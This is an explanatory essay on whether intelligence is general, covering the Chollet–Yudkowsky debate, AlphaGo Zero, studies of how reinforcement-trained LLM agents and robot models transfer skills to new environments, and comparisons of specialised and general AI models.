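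This clearly shows that a group can adapt to a problem by keeping what works, without anyone knowing why it works. But the problem was small, and every participant got an accurate measurement of the wheel's speed. Other inventions need theory, and it is hard to imagine a chain of people arriving at a Moon rocket by trial and error without it. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner, which cools a house by compressing a gas and letting it expand. Someone in 1517 who saw the design would not recognise it as a way of cooling anything, because nobody yet knew how pressure and temperature are related.

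Capable people can fail to survive where others live well if they lack local knowledge. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but they grew weaker even though they ate large amounts of it every day. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that reduces the harm, but the explorers knew only part of the method. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

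The explorers had the same kind of brain as the people around them, so the difference lay in what each group had learned. The three hungry men had only weeks to solve the problem, and they couldn't tell from the taste of a nardoo cake what was wrong with it. Henrich's case is strong evidence that an individual can fail badly in a new environment without other people's knowledge, but weaker evidence against human generality. King survived there once he had people to learn from, and the first people to reach Australia had no locals to teach them. They or their descendants must have worked out how to use nardoo, perhaps slowly and without understanding it, much as the wheel became faster.

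### Does human intelligence lie mostly in civilisation?

Chollet drew a much stronger conclusion from such facts in a 2017 essay. He wrote that human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, in our civilisation, and that brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and would probably have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet's most extreme example is feral children, who grow up without human company. He says they "become effectively animals" and can't acquire language even after returning to society.

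Chollet acknowledged that evidence from children who grew up without human company is relatively scarce. It is also hard to interpret, because these children have usually suffered hunger, injury or severe neglect, and some may have had disabilities before they were abandoned. Even if he is right about what happens to them, Yudkowsky's comparison to sight in the MIRI reply suggests another explanation. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in an animal that grows up without light, yet no one concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Natural selection can build a brain that relies on anything its environment always supplies. Children have always grown up around other people, so a human brain may need company to develop, even if much of its ability comes from its own structure.

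The reply is sound, but it only shows that we can't use feral children to measure how much the brain and culture each contribute. In the 1930s and 1940s, American psychologists raised young chimpanzees at home, almost as if they were children. The chimpanzees picked up some human habits but came nowhere near human language. A human brain without culture and a chimpanzee brain surrounded by culture both fall far short of an ordinary person. Human intelligence therefore seems to depend on the brain and culture together, and it makes little sense to ask which provides most of it.

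Humans also had to create the culture they learn from. Yudkowsky points out that a chimpanzee's brain is also just one part of a larger system, but humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees live in groups too, and some communities hand down the use of tools, but only humans have built up a body of knowledge that includes writing, surgery and air travel. Something about humans made that possible, most likely a combination of better reasoning and a greater ability to learn from others.

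Adding more people isn't enough, either. Yudkowsky mentions a game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated in an online forum. One game can't prove much, and Kasparov had himself learned from generations of earlier players. But the result suggests that a culture's strength depends more on how well people preserve and combine what they know than on how many people are thinking.

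This process has produced tools that take people where their bodies can't go. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humans with the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles an hour, and the sperm whale, which can dive miles deep. Neither animal can do what the other does, but people have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale "inside metal shells of our own design", and they have also walked on the Moon.

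In one respect, though, these tools make the environment less new. A submarine keeps its crew in dry air at a comfortable pressure, and a spacesuit gives an astronaut some of the conditions of Earth. The person inside needs to adapt much less than "walking on the Moon" suggests. The designers showed more generality, because they had to predict what a body would meet in a place where nobody had been.

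Whether a person seems general therefore depends on what we count as part of the agent. One unequipped person in an unfamiliar desert is a fairly weak generalist, as the Burke and Wills expedition showed. The same person with a library, a workshop and colleagues can do far more, and a whole society can do more still. None of these is the only correct unit, but a comparison between an AI and a person should give both similar access to resources such as a library, both while they learn and while they do the task.

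### What AlphaGo Zero's three days prove

If individual people depend so heavily on accumulated knowledge, an artificial agent might be unable to go far beyond what civilisation has already learned. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this is the board game Go. People have played Go for thousands of years, and its experts learn from recorded games and stronger players. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that even the most talented person, working out the game alone, could not beat a competent professional. Google DeepMind's first champion program, AlphaGo, also began with recorded human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, and within three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human.

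This disproves the general claim that no single agent can get much further than humanity's accumulated efforts. Yudkowsky also writes that civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play; we didn't learn from aliens", so he sees no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't surpass human knowledge of science and reasoning in the same way. He challenges anyone who disagrees to say what makes those subjects different from Go.

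Part of the answer is that a computer can easily generate its own experience of Go. The rules are complete and never change, so it can play without a board, an opponent or any contact with the world. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in those three days. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so the program had the experience of about 27 such careers. It learned in very little time but needed a lot of experience, and Chollet's definition of intelligence is based on how much experience a learner needs.

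Most environments don't allow that much practice. A soufflé takes about 25 minutes to bake, so 4.9 million attempts would take one oven more than 230 years. A cook could use thousands of ovens or a computer simulation, but the simulation would need accurate facts about eggs and heat, which somebody must first discover by observing real eggs being heated. Mistakes also do more harm outside a game. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of times and start again, while the explorers at Cooper Creek could not test even a few diets.

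Each game of Go also ends with a clear result, and both players can see the whole board throughout. Self-play also provides an opponent who is always equally strong, so the game is never too hard or too easy to learn from. A scientist usually has none of these advantages. An experiment can fail because the theory is wrong or because the equipment is faulty, and the problems don't start easy and get harder as the scientist improves.

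These differences are matters of degree, and some valuable work resembles Go. A computer can test a program or check each step of a formal mathematical proof in far less time than a chemist needs to grow a crystal. The AlphaGo Zero argument is strong for such work, where human knowledge does little to limit what an agent can achieve. It is weaker for cookery, medicine and the discovery of new physical laws, because much of the evidence an agent needs there comes from physical events that take time. Progress in these fields could take longer than AlphaGo Zero's three days of training and still be fast by human standards, because a fast agent could choose better experiments, run many at once and learn more from each.

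An AI does not have to start from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did. Yudkowsky suggests that it could also learn from online papers and databases. If Chollet is right that much of human intelligence is in our civilisation, then much of it is in writing, where a machine can read it. An AI that learned this way would depend heavily on human culture, as every human scientist does. Written records would not teach it everything, because people pass on some skills by demonstration and never write them down.

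*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a variant of the Go program's method later broke records in chess, and that the method could also master Atari video games. The learning method is general, but no single trained player is. DeepMind trained a new network for each board game, and the network that plays Go at a superhuman level can't play chess until someone trains it again.

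## Do AI agents carry what they learn in one environment to another?

An agent built on a language model is more flexible than a network that only plays Go. It can read a description of an online shop, a video game or a laboratory and write its actions as text, so researchers can train it in one environment and measure how its performance changes in others. Small models improve mostly in the environment where they trained. Training in many environments helps more, but it is unclear whether this teaches an agent a general method for handling new environments or just more specific skills.

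### Training an agent and testing it elsewhere

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. For an agent that has to buy a blue cotton shirt in a simulated shop, it works like this:

1. The agent reads the instruction and the current page.
2. It writes out some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a click.
3. The shop returns a new page, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of turns.
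4. The environment gives the whole attempt a reward between 0 and 1.
5. After several attempts at the same task, the training program adjusts the model so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely.

A common method for the last step, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{SD}(R)}$$

- R<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i.
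- mean(R) and SD(R) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
- A<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's advantage. The program makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A<sub>i</sub> is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the agent must succeed occasionally before this training can improve it.

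To find out whether what the agent learned in the shop is useful elsewhere, researchers need a held-out environment, one they use only for testing. They measure transfer by comparing the agent's score there before and after it trains in the shop.

### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test with two versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. The versions had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. There were five text environments:

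- WebShop is an online shop.
- SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with the help of a search engine.
- TextCraft is a game about crafting Minecraft items.
- ALFWorld is a household with rooms and objects.
- BabyAI is a small grid world in which the agent moves around and picks things up.

Xi and colleagues trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The table gives the changes in the 7B model's score, out of 100.

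| Training environment | Change at home | Average change elsewhere | Best result elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | SearchQA, +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |

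On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in other environments. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Training in one environment usually improved scores in the others, as it did in 15 of 20 cases for the 7B model. But the test sets had only 90 to 400 tasks each, so changes of a point or two could be due to chance.

Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7B model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, so the agents weren't simply memorising tasks. The model had learned how WebShop works, but most of that knowledge didn't help in a household or a grid world.

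The clearest positive transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop: training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one case Xi and colleagues describe, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. Both environments have a search box, so the transfer fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that skills transfer between tasks with common elements.

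The worst negative transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where training on BabyAI lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

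Next, they trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, using all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the model's score in the first by only about two points on average, and by nine at most. For example, its WebShop score was 86.5 after training in WebShop and 86.3 after further training in TextCraft.

Xi and colleagues also write that these agents generally matched or exceeded agents trained only in the second environment. In their detailed results, however, the agents with earlier training elsewhere scored lower in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average. Training in one environment first therefore did not generally raise the final score in the next, though the agent might still have learned faster there. Training in a second environment also added little in the three environments the agent had still not seen, where the average gain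 was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one.

Finally, they trained the model on a mixture of all five environments. It performed well overall, and training it on them one after another worked about as well. A small model can therefore hold several skills at once with little interference. This experiment doesn't test transfer, though, because they didn't hold out any environment.

### What makes a training environment carry over?

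Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which properties of a training environment help an agent carry what it learns to other environments. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so reinforcement learning had too few successes to learn from. They therefore first trained a version of the model on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld.

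They trained this version further in a single environment and tested it in the other three. The score fell in all 12 held-out cases. The table also shows the two properties that Liu and colleagues consider most important: how much text describes the agent's situation at each step, and how many steps an attempt takes, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps.

| Training environment | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Change at home | Average change elsewhere |
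|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The losses contrast with the small gains that Xi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that this model had already practised in three of the four environments, so it had more skill to lose.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training carries over better from environments that give the agent more to read and require harder planning. Alternatively, training on ALFWorld may have lowered scores elsewhere the most because it changed the model the most. To test this, they trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the model's Sokoban score had risen by 68 points. Its scores elsewhere had then fallen by an average of 4.7 points, still less than after training on ALFWorld. But four environments are too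 few to establish which properties matter, especially when Sokoban's and ALFWorld's planning scores differ by only two steps. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

Realism mattered less than one might expect. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving between rooms and handling objects, but training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0, while training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered it only to 13.0. Because the score fell in both cases, "better generalisation" here means only that training did less damage to existing skills.

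The evidence on how much the agent has to read is stronger, because Liu and colleagues changed that amount directly. In half of the training attempts they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task. Performance in the training environment barely changed. Scores in other environments were higher in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain across all 15 was 2.8 points. An agent that has to ignore irrelevant details may rely less on the exact wording of its training environment. Most of the scores were still below those of the model before reinforcement learning.

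They also tested two choices about the model. The first was mid-training, which is extra training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. It helped the model keep its performance in the environments those examples covered. When the model later trained on Sokoban, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 34.0 with mid-training, and from 34.4 to 15.0 without it. The effect reversed for Sokoban, which was not in the mid-training data. After the model trained on WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with mid-training and hardly changed without it. A developer who doesn't know which environments an agent will meet should therefore make mid-training cover as many as possible.

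The second choice was whether the agent writes out its reasoning before each action. An agent that was mid-trained and then trained in ALFWorld scored 30.5 on WebShop with step-by-step reasoning and 1.0 without it. Reasoning often made no difference in the training environment, where an agent can succeed by learning which action usually follows which observation. Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off during both training and testing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from one or both. Several agents did better on Sokoban without reasoning.

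### From five environments to two thousand

Both studies used small models and at most five training environments. Larger models might transfer more, because they start with more knowledge that applies to several environments. Studies with many more environments have so far mostly used small models too.

*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, built 1,978 environments, each with a database and a set of software tools for reading and changing it. The researchers trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. As the number of training environments increased from zero to 1,978, the average score on four held-out tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Web search improved most, from 7% to 47%. The gains shrank after about 500 environments.

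Those four tests overstate how well the training carried over. One of them, which uses the database program Postgres, comes from a group of five tests. The full training, in nearly 2,000 environments, raised the small 14B model's score on it from 9.5% to 38.1%. But on another test in the group, which uses the code-sharing site GitHub, the model scored 4.4% both before and after. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading model, scored 47.8% on the GitHub test. Outsiders can't check which environments GPT-5.2 trained in, so the comparison doesn't show how it learned to do the task.

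*EnvFactory* (2026) found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters improved on unfamiliar tool-use tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 85, with diminishing returns.

Training in more environments often means more practice, so a higher score doesn't always show that variety helped. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a better test. One model trained on 25,000 real programming problems and another on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments. The second model had less data but improved more on mathematics, which neither had practised. Variety seems a likely reason, although the problems also differed in other ways.

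The kind of variety probably matters as well. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks to one world from adding worlds with different rules. An agent that does a thousand tasks in one shop can succeed by learning how that shop works. If the rules keep changing, it has to work out the new ones to earn its reward. The argument is sound but incomplete, because an agent could also cope with a thousand sets of rules by learning each one separately.

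### Game agents in unfamiliar worlds

Google DeepMind's XLand (2021) trained agents on a huge number of computer-generated games in one simulated world. The company's Gato (2022) used a single network to play Atari games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. More recent agents start from a large language model, so they know a great deal about a new game before they play it.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes one such agent, a version of DeepMind's Gemini model trained in ten virtual environments, mostly commercial video games. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person does. General knowledge was not enough without practice in acting, as two ordinary Gemini models succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the same environments.

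DeepMind then tested the trained agent in two held-out games, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in each, and completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. The predecessor could do only two kinds of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. People who had played other video games but not these succeeded on their first attempts in about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. The team says SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

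These games were only partly new to the agent. People have written a lot about Minecraft, and Gemini's training data included some of it. ASKA is more recent, but it involves gathering wood, crafting tools and fighting, as several of the training games do. The team also tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic scenes generated by another AI model, where it could walk to a named landmark. This shows that its skills don't depend on the look of a particular game, though walking to a landmark is a simple task.

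Learning to play games weakened some of the model's other skills. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. *SIMA 2* calls this a minor regression, which understates the last two drops. The team had mixed ordinary training data with the gameplay to limit such losses.

### Robots in new homes and new bodies

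A robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find its way around new cupboards, but it can often use the same movements as before. *RoboCasa365* (2026) measured how much training in more kitchens helps. Simulated robots trained in 5, 25 or 2,500 kitchens, then attempted tasks in ten new ones, where they succeeded 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of the time, respectively. Going from 5 to 25 kitchens added ten percentage points, and going from 25 to 2,500 added about five more.

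Results from real homes are more encouraging. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a robot model tested on household tasks in homes it had never seen. The model performed better the more environments it had trained in, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as one that had also trained in the test homes. Other kinds of training data also helped. The model's success rate at putting unfamiliar objects into a drawer was 94%, but it fell to 74% when pictures and text from the web were left out of training, and to 49% when data from other types of robot was left out.

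Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested whether the same company's later model could fold shirts with a larger and heavier pair of robot arms. Most of the shirt-folding data came from small, light robots, and none came from the larger arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert human operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. Operators of the small robots had often tilted the gripper, but the model adapted to the larger arms by gripping the cloth from directly above.

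This is much stronger transfer than the small language models showed, and it partly answers Chollet's doubts about putting a mind in a new body. But the new body was still a pair of robot arms with simple grippers, and the model had trained on other tasks with those arms. A change of body is harder without such practice. *RDT2* (2026) describes a model trained on human demonstrations with no robot data, which could carry out basic tasks on robots it had never controlled, with unfamiliar objects and scenes, but its success rate was "not high".

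Ai and colleagues also ran one of the best-controlled tests of whether varied training data helps. They trained one copy of the model without the 20% of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. The two copies had the same amount of data, but the one without the diverse tasks did much worse at short tasks that neither had seen. An agent trained in varied conditions can thus do better in new ones, much as the mites that had alternated between wheat and barley did better on unfamiliar grasses.

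### A general method or a larger stock of skills?

Two cooks could both do well in an unfamiliar kitchen for different reasons. One has worked in 500 kitchens and has probably used a similar cooker before, while the other has worked in ten but knows how to test an unfamiliar cooker and learn from a burnt pan. Their first meals might be equally good, but the second cook should improve faster if the kitchen is unlike any other.

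Much of the evidence from robots fits the first description. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) argues that a robot handles an unfamiliar kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen by combining skills it already has, and that more diverse data gives it more skills to combine. The model π0.7 could do short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan, but it could cook a sweet potato in an air fryer only when a person talked it through steps like picking up the potato and opening the air fryer. The model had the separate skills but couldn't plan how to combine them. After the researchers trained a planning model on those spoken instructions, the robot could do such tasks alone about as well as it had with a coach.

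An agent with a few hundred skills can combine them to do a very large number of tasks. It should still fail in an environment that requires a skill it lacks. The GitHub test in *Agent-World* may be an example of such a failure.

There is also evidence that agents can learn a method. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained language models to answer questions by searching a fictional world, then tested them in newly generated worlds that shared no facts with the training data. The agents did about as well in the new worlds, including one ten times larger. Those built on Qwen2.5 also made more searches when a question required more steps. The agents can't have memorised the answers, so they must have learned how to search. But searching worked the same way in the new worlds, so they learned a method for one family of environments.

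A harder test would change the rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes PuzzleJAX, a collection of more than 2,500 games with different logic, whereas many benchmarks only add new levels to the same game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and tests a game-playing program on newly written games whose rules were not available while the program was being designed. The program can get the legal moves and the result of each from the game, so it needs a general method of planning but, unlike an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen, doesn't also have to discover the rules.

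To separate the two explanations, researchers could train several copies of one model for the same total number of attempts, spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 environments. They would then test each copy in new environments, some similar to the training ones and some with unfamiliar rules, and record its score on the first, tenth and hundredth attempts. If variety only enlarges the stock of things the model has learned, the copy trained on 1,000 environments should start ahead in the similar environments but have little or no advantage in the unfamiliar ones. If variety teaches a general method of learning, that copy should improve faster in the unfamiliar environments, even if its first attempts there are no better than the others'.

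Most of the studies above report how well an agent performs when it first enters an environment, so they can't show how quickly it learns there. People would be hard to beat at learning quickly. When DeepMind recruited beginners to compare with SIMA 2, it could use only their first attempts, because they learned how the game worked within two or three tasks and were no longer beginners.

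## Does a specialist AI outperform a general one at the specialist's task?

When Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to play video games, the model's scores in mathematics and science fell. Goldfeder and colleagues see this kind of loss as a reason to build specialists. They argue that a system that uses all its capacity and computing for one task will usually beat one that must also do unrelated tasks. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 support part of this claim: extra training in one field usually makes a model better at that field, but it often still performs worse than a newer or larger general model. Purpose-built systems have had their clearest successes with data very different from ordinary text, such as the shapes of proteins.

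### When two tasks pull one parameter in opposite directions

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its error, or loss. The gradient gives the direction and steepness in which each parameter would increase the loss, and training moves the parameter the other way. If two tasks share a parameter, their gradients can conflict. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and two tasks with these losses:

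$$L_A = (w-2)^2 \qquad\qquad L_B = (w+1)^2$$

If one model uses a single parameter, w, for two tasks, training on one task can worsen the other. In a simple example, task A's loss is (w − 2)², which is lowest at w = 2, and task B's is (w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. At w = 0, the gradient is −4 for task A and +2 for task B, which sum to −2. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.2, which lowers task A's loss from 4 to 3.24 but raises task B's from 1 to 1.44. Training eventually settles at w = 0.5, where the two gradients cancel and each task has a loss of 2.25. Separate models for the two tasks would each reach zero loss. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this negative transfer within a model whenever tasks compete for the same parameters.

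A second parameter, v, removes the conflict. If the model uses w for task A and w + v for task B, then w = 2 and v = −3 give a loss of zero on both. The model needs only some spare capacity and information about which task it is doing. For a language model, the request usually provides that information.

Sharing across tasks can also help, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept. Suppose the best value is 2.0 for one task and 2.2 for the other, and a model must estimate each from ten examples whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. A specialist that averages its own ten examples has an expected squared error of 0.10. A generalist that averages all twenty gets an estimate near 2.1, which is slightly wrong for both tasks but less noisy, so its expected squared error is only 0.06. With a million examples of each task, the specialist's error almost vanishes, while the generalist's stays at about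 0.01. A specialist should therefore do best when it has plenty of data on a task that has little in common with others.

### Specialised parts inside a general model

Many large language models keep some of their parameters apart, in a design called a mixture of experts. At certain layers the network contains many small subnetworks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

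$$y(x) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

- x is the network's internal representation of the token, and y(x) is the output of the layer.
- E<sub>i</sub>(x) is the output of expert i.
- g<sub>i</sub>(x) is the weight the router gives to that expert. Only the k experts with the highest weights do any work.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) uses an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active for any one token.

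Goldfeder and colleagues treat this design as an admission that uniform sharing doesn't work, and say such models do best "through internal specialization". But developers also choose it to save money, because it lets them add parameters without adding much calculation per token. The experts also don't necessarily specialize by topic. In 2024, Mistral examined its Mixtral model and found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts the router chose, though there were some patterns related to syntax. The experts also train together and share the rest of the network. Their success shows that a model needn't use every parameter for every input, but not that a model meant to predict protein structures should be trained only on proteins.

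Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that planning is intractable in the worst case, so an agent that restricts itself to one kind of problem can avoid much computation. This argument applies to an agent that must solve every planning problem. But a general agent can give up on those it can't feasibly solve, and use a specialist's shortcuts once it recognises the kind of problem it has.

### Armstrong's lopsided design

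Even if specialists are better at their own tasks, a developer might still prefer an all-rounder. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a small model of this choice in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. An AI has three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is their product. Armstrong supposed that these three designs take the same effort to build:

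| Abilities | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the abilities penalises weakness, since a zero in any of them would leave the AI with no power. The most lopsided design still has the most power because Armstrong assumed that some points take less effort to gain than others. Going from the second design to the third multiplies one ability by five and divides another by four, so power rises by a quarter. If the same effort produced only 80 points in the strongest ability, the two designs would tie. If every point took the same effort, the lopsided design's 110 points could instead be spread evenly, with about 36.7 in each ability. This would give a power of more than 49,000, about 20 times as much.

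Armstrong also assumed that specialists combine badly. In his example, joining a (100, 5, 5) design to a (5, 100, 5) one produces only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205. If each part kept its strength, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. His reason for the first assumption was that improving a socially skilled AI's spatial ability might upset the delicate balance behind its social skill, but he gave no measurements of effort or power. Under this model, lopsided AIs would be the ones to build, though Armstrong remained convinced that general intelligence was possible.

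The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that people learned hundreds or thousands of trades, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution could produce a specialised intelligence for any of them. This needs explaining if the best way to master a field is to build a specialist from the start. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide. He answered that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", and that human society became powerful slowly, by building on past knowledge.

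Dai's argument is strong for tasks that nobody foresaw, because a generalist can start on them immediately. Humans could not have evolved specifically for chemical engineering, for example. The argument is weaker for tasks that engineers can choose in advance, because they can design a system for the task, as DeepMind did for proteins. Dai's chemical engineers also had to specialise before they became good at their work. Developers now build most specialised language models in a similar way, by training a general model first and then specialising it.

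### The same model before and after specialising

Comparing a general model with a specialised copy of itself is the cleanest way to see what specialisation adds. Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned two NVIDIA models for programming contests by training them further on worked solutions to 22,000 problems. The smaller model learned from 1.2 million solutions. They tested the models on the 2025 problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 models with MedGemma, a version trained further on medicine. They scored each model by a weighted average of how often it beat the others across 19 medical tests.

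| General model | Test | Before specialising | After specialising | Best general model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (30 billion parameters) | IOI 2025 | 21.7% | 48.5% | GLM-5.2, 66.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion) | IOI 2025 | 45.5% | 50.7% | GLM-5.2, 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | Medmarks | 32.1% | 37.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 66.3% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | Medmarks | 46.1% | 50.2% | Gemini 3 Pro, 66.3% |

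Every fine-tuned model beat the model it was built from but lost to the best general model. Data and computing were unequal in both comparisons. The fine-tuned models had extra training, and the best general models came from different developers or had far more resources.

Specialising can still save money. After fine-tuning, the small Nemotron model scored higher on the IOI problems than the original large model, which has 18 times as many parameters. The original large model scored slightly higher on two other programming tests.

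The worked solutions came from another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3% on the IOI problems, more than either of the models trained on them. When Ficek and colleagues used solutions from GLM-5.2 instead, the large Nemotron model rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. On a different programming test, the small Nemotron model rose from 17.6% to 71.6%, passing DeepSeek's 69.5%. These specialists therefore owe much of their skill to stronger general models, but a specialist can score higher than the model whose solutions it was trained on.

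Other medical comparisons are less favourable to specialists. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two models by about 17% and 20% relative to their originals, yet Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested whether models could critically assess biomedical articles, and only one pair of general and specialised models differed significantly. Among models that also interpret medical images, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often did better on the image types they had trained on but had trouble with rarer ones, where general models were a reasonable alternative.

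Developers can also specialise the procedure around a model. For the live 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues combined their fine-tuned large model with a search that wrote 200 solutions to a problem, submitted ten, and used the marks to write better ones. The search ran for up to five rounds, with 1,000 solutions in the last, and used as many as 760 graphics processors. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. No general model was given the same search and computing power, so the result doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had already reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems by applying a contest-specific search to gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI. The Japanese company Sakana AI put several general models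 inside software built for optimisation problems, and its agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people.

### General models that overtook specialists

A specialist AI can outperform the general model it was built from but soon fall behind a newer general model. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three systems on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The general model o1 had a rating of 1673. OpenAI made a specialist, o1-ioi, by giving a copy of o1 more training on programming and a hand-designed method for choosing among its answers, which together raised the rating to 2214. OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2724 without the hand-designed method.

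On the 2024 IOI problems, the general model o3 scored 395.64 points and the specialist o1-ioi scored 213, with each allowed 50 submissions per problem. o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem, while o3 generated about 1,000 for each whole problem. o3 had also learned to check its faster programs against slow, simple ones, which partly replaced the technique people had designed for o1-ioi. The comparison was far from equal, though, because o3 had more training and newer data.

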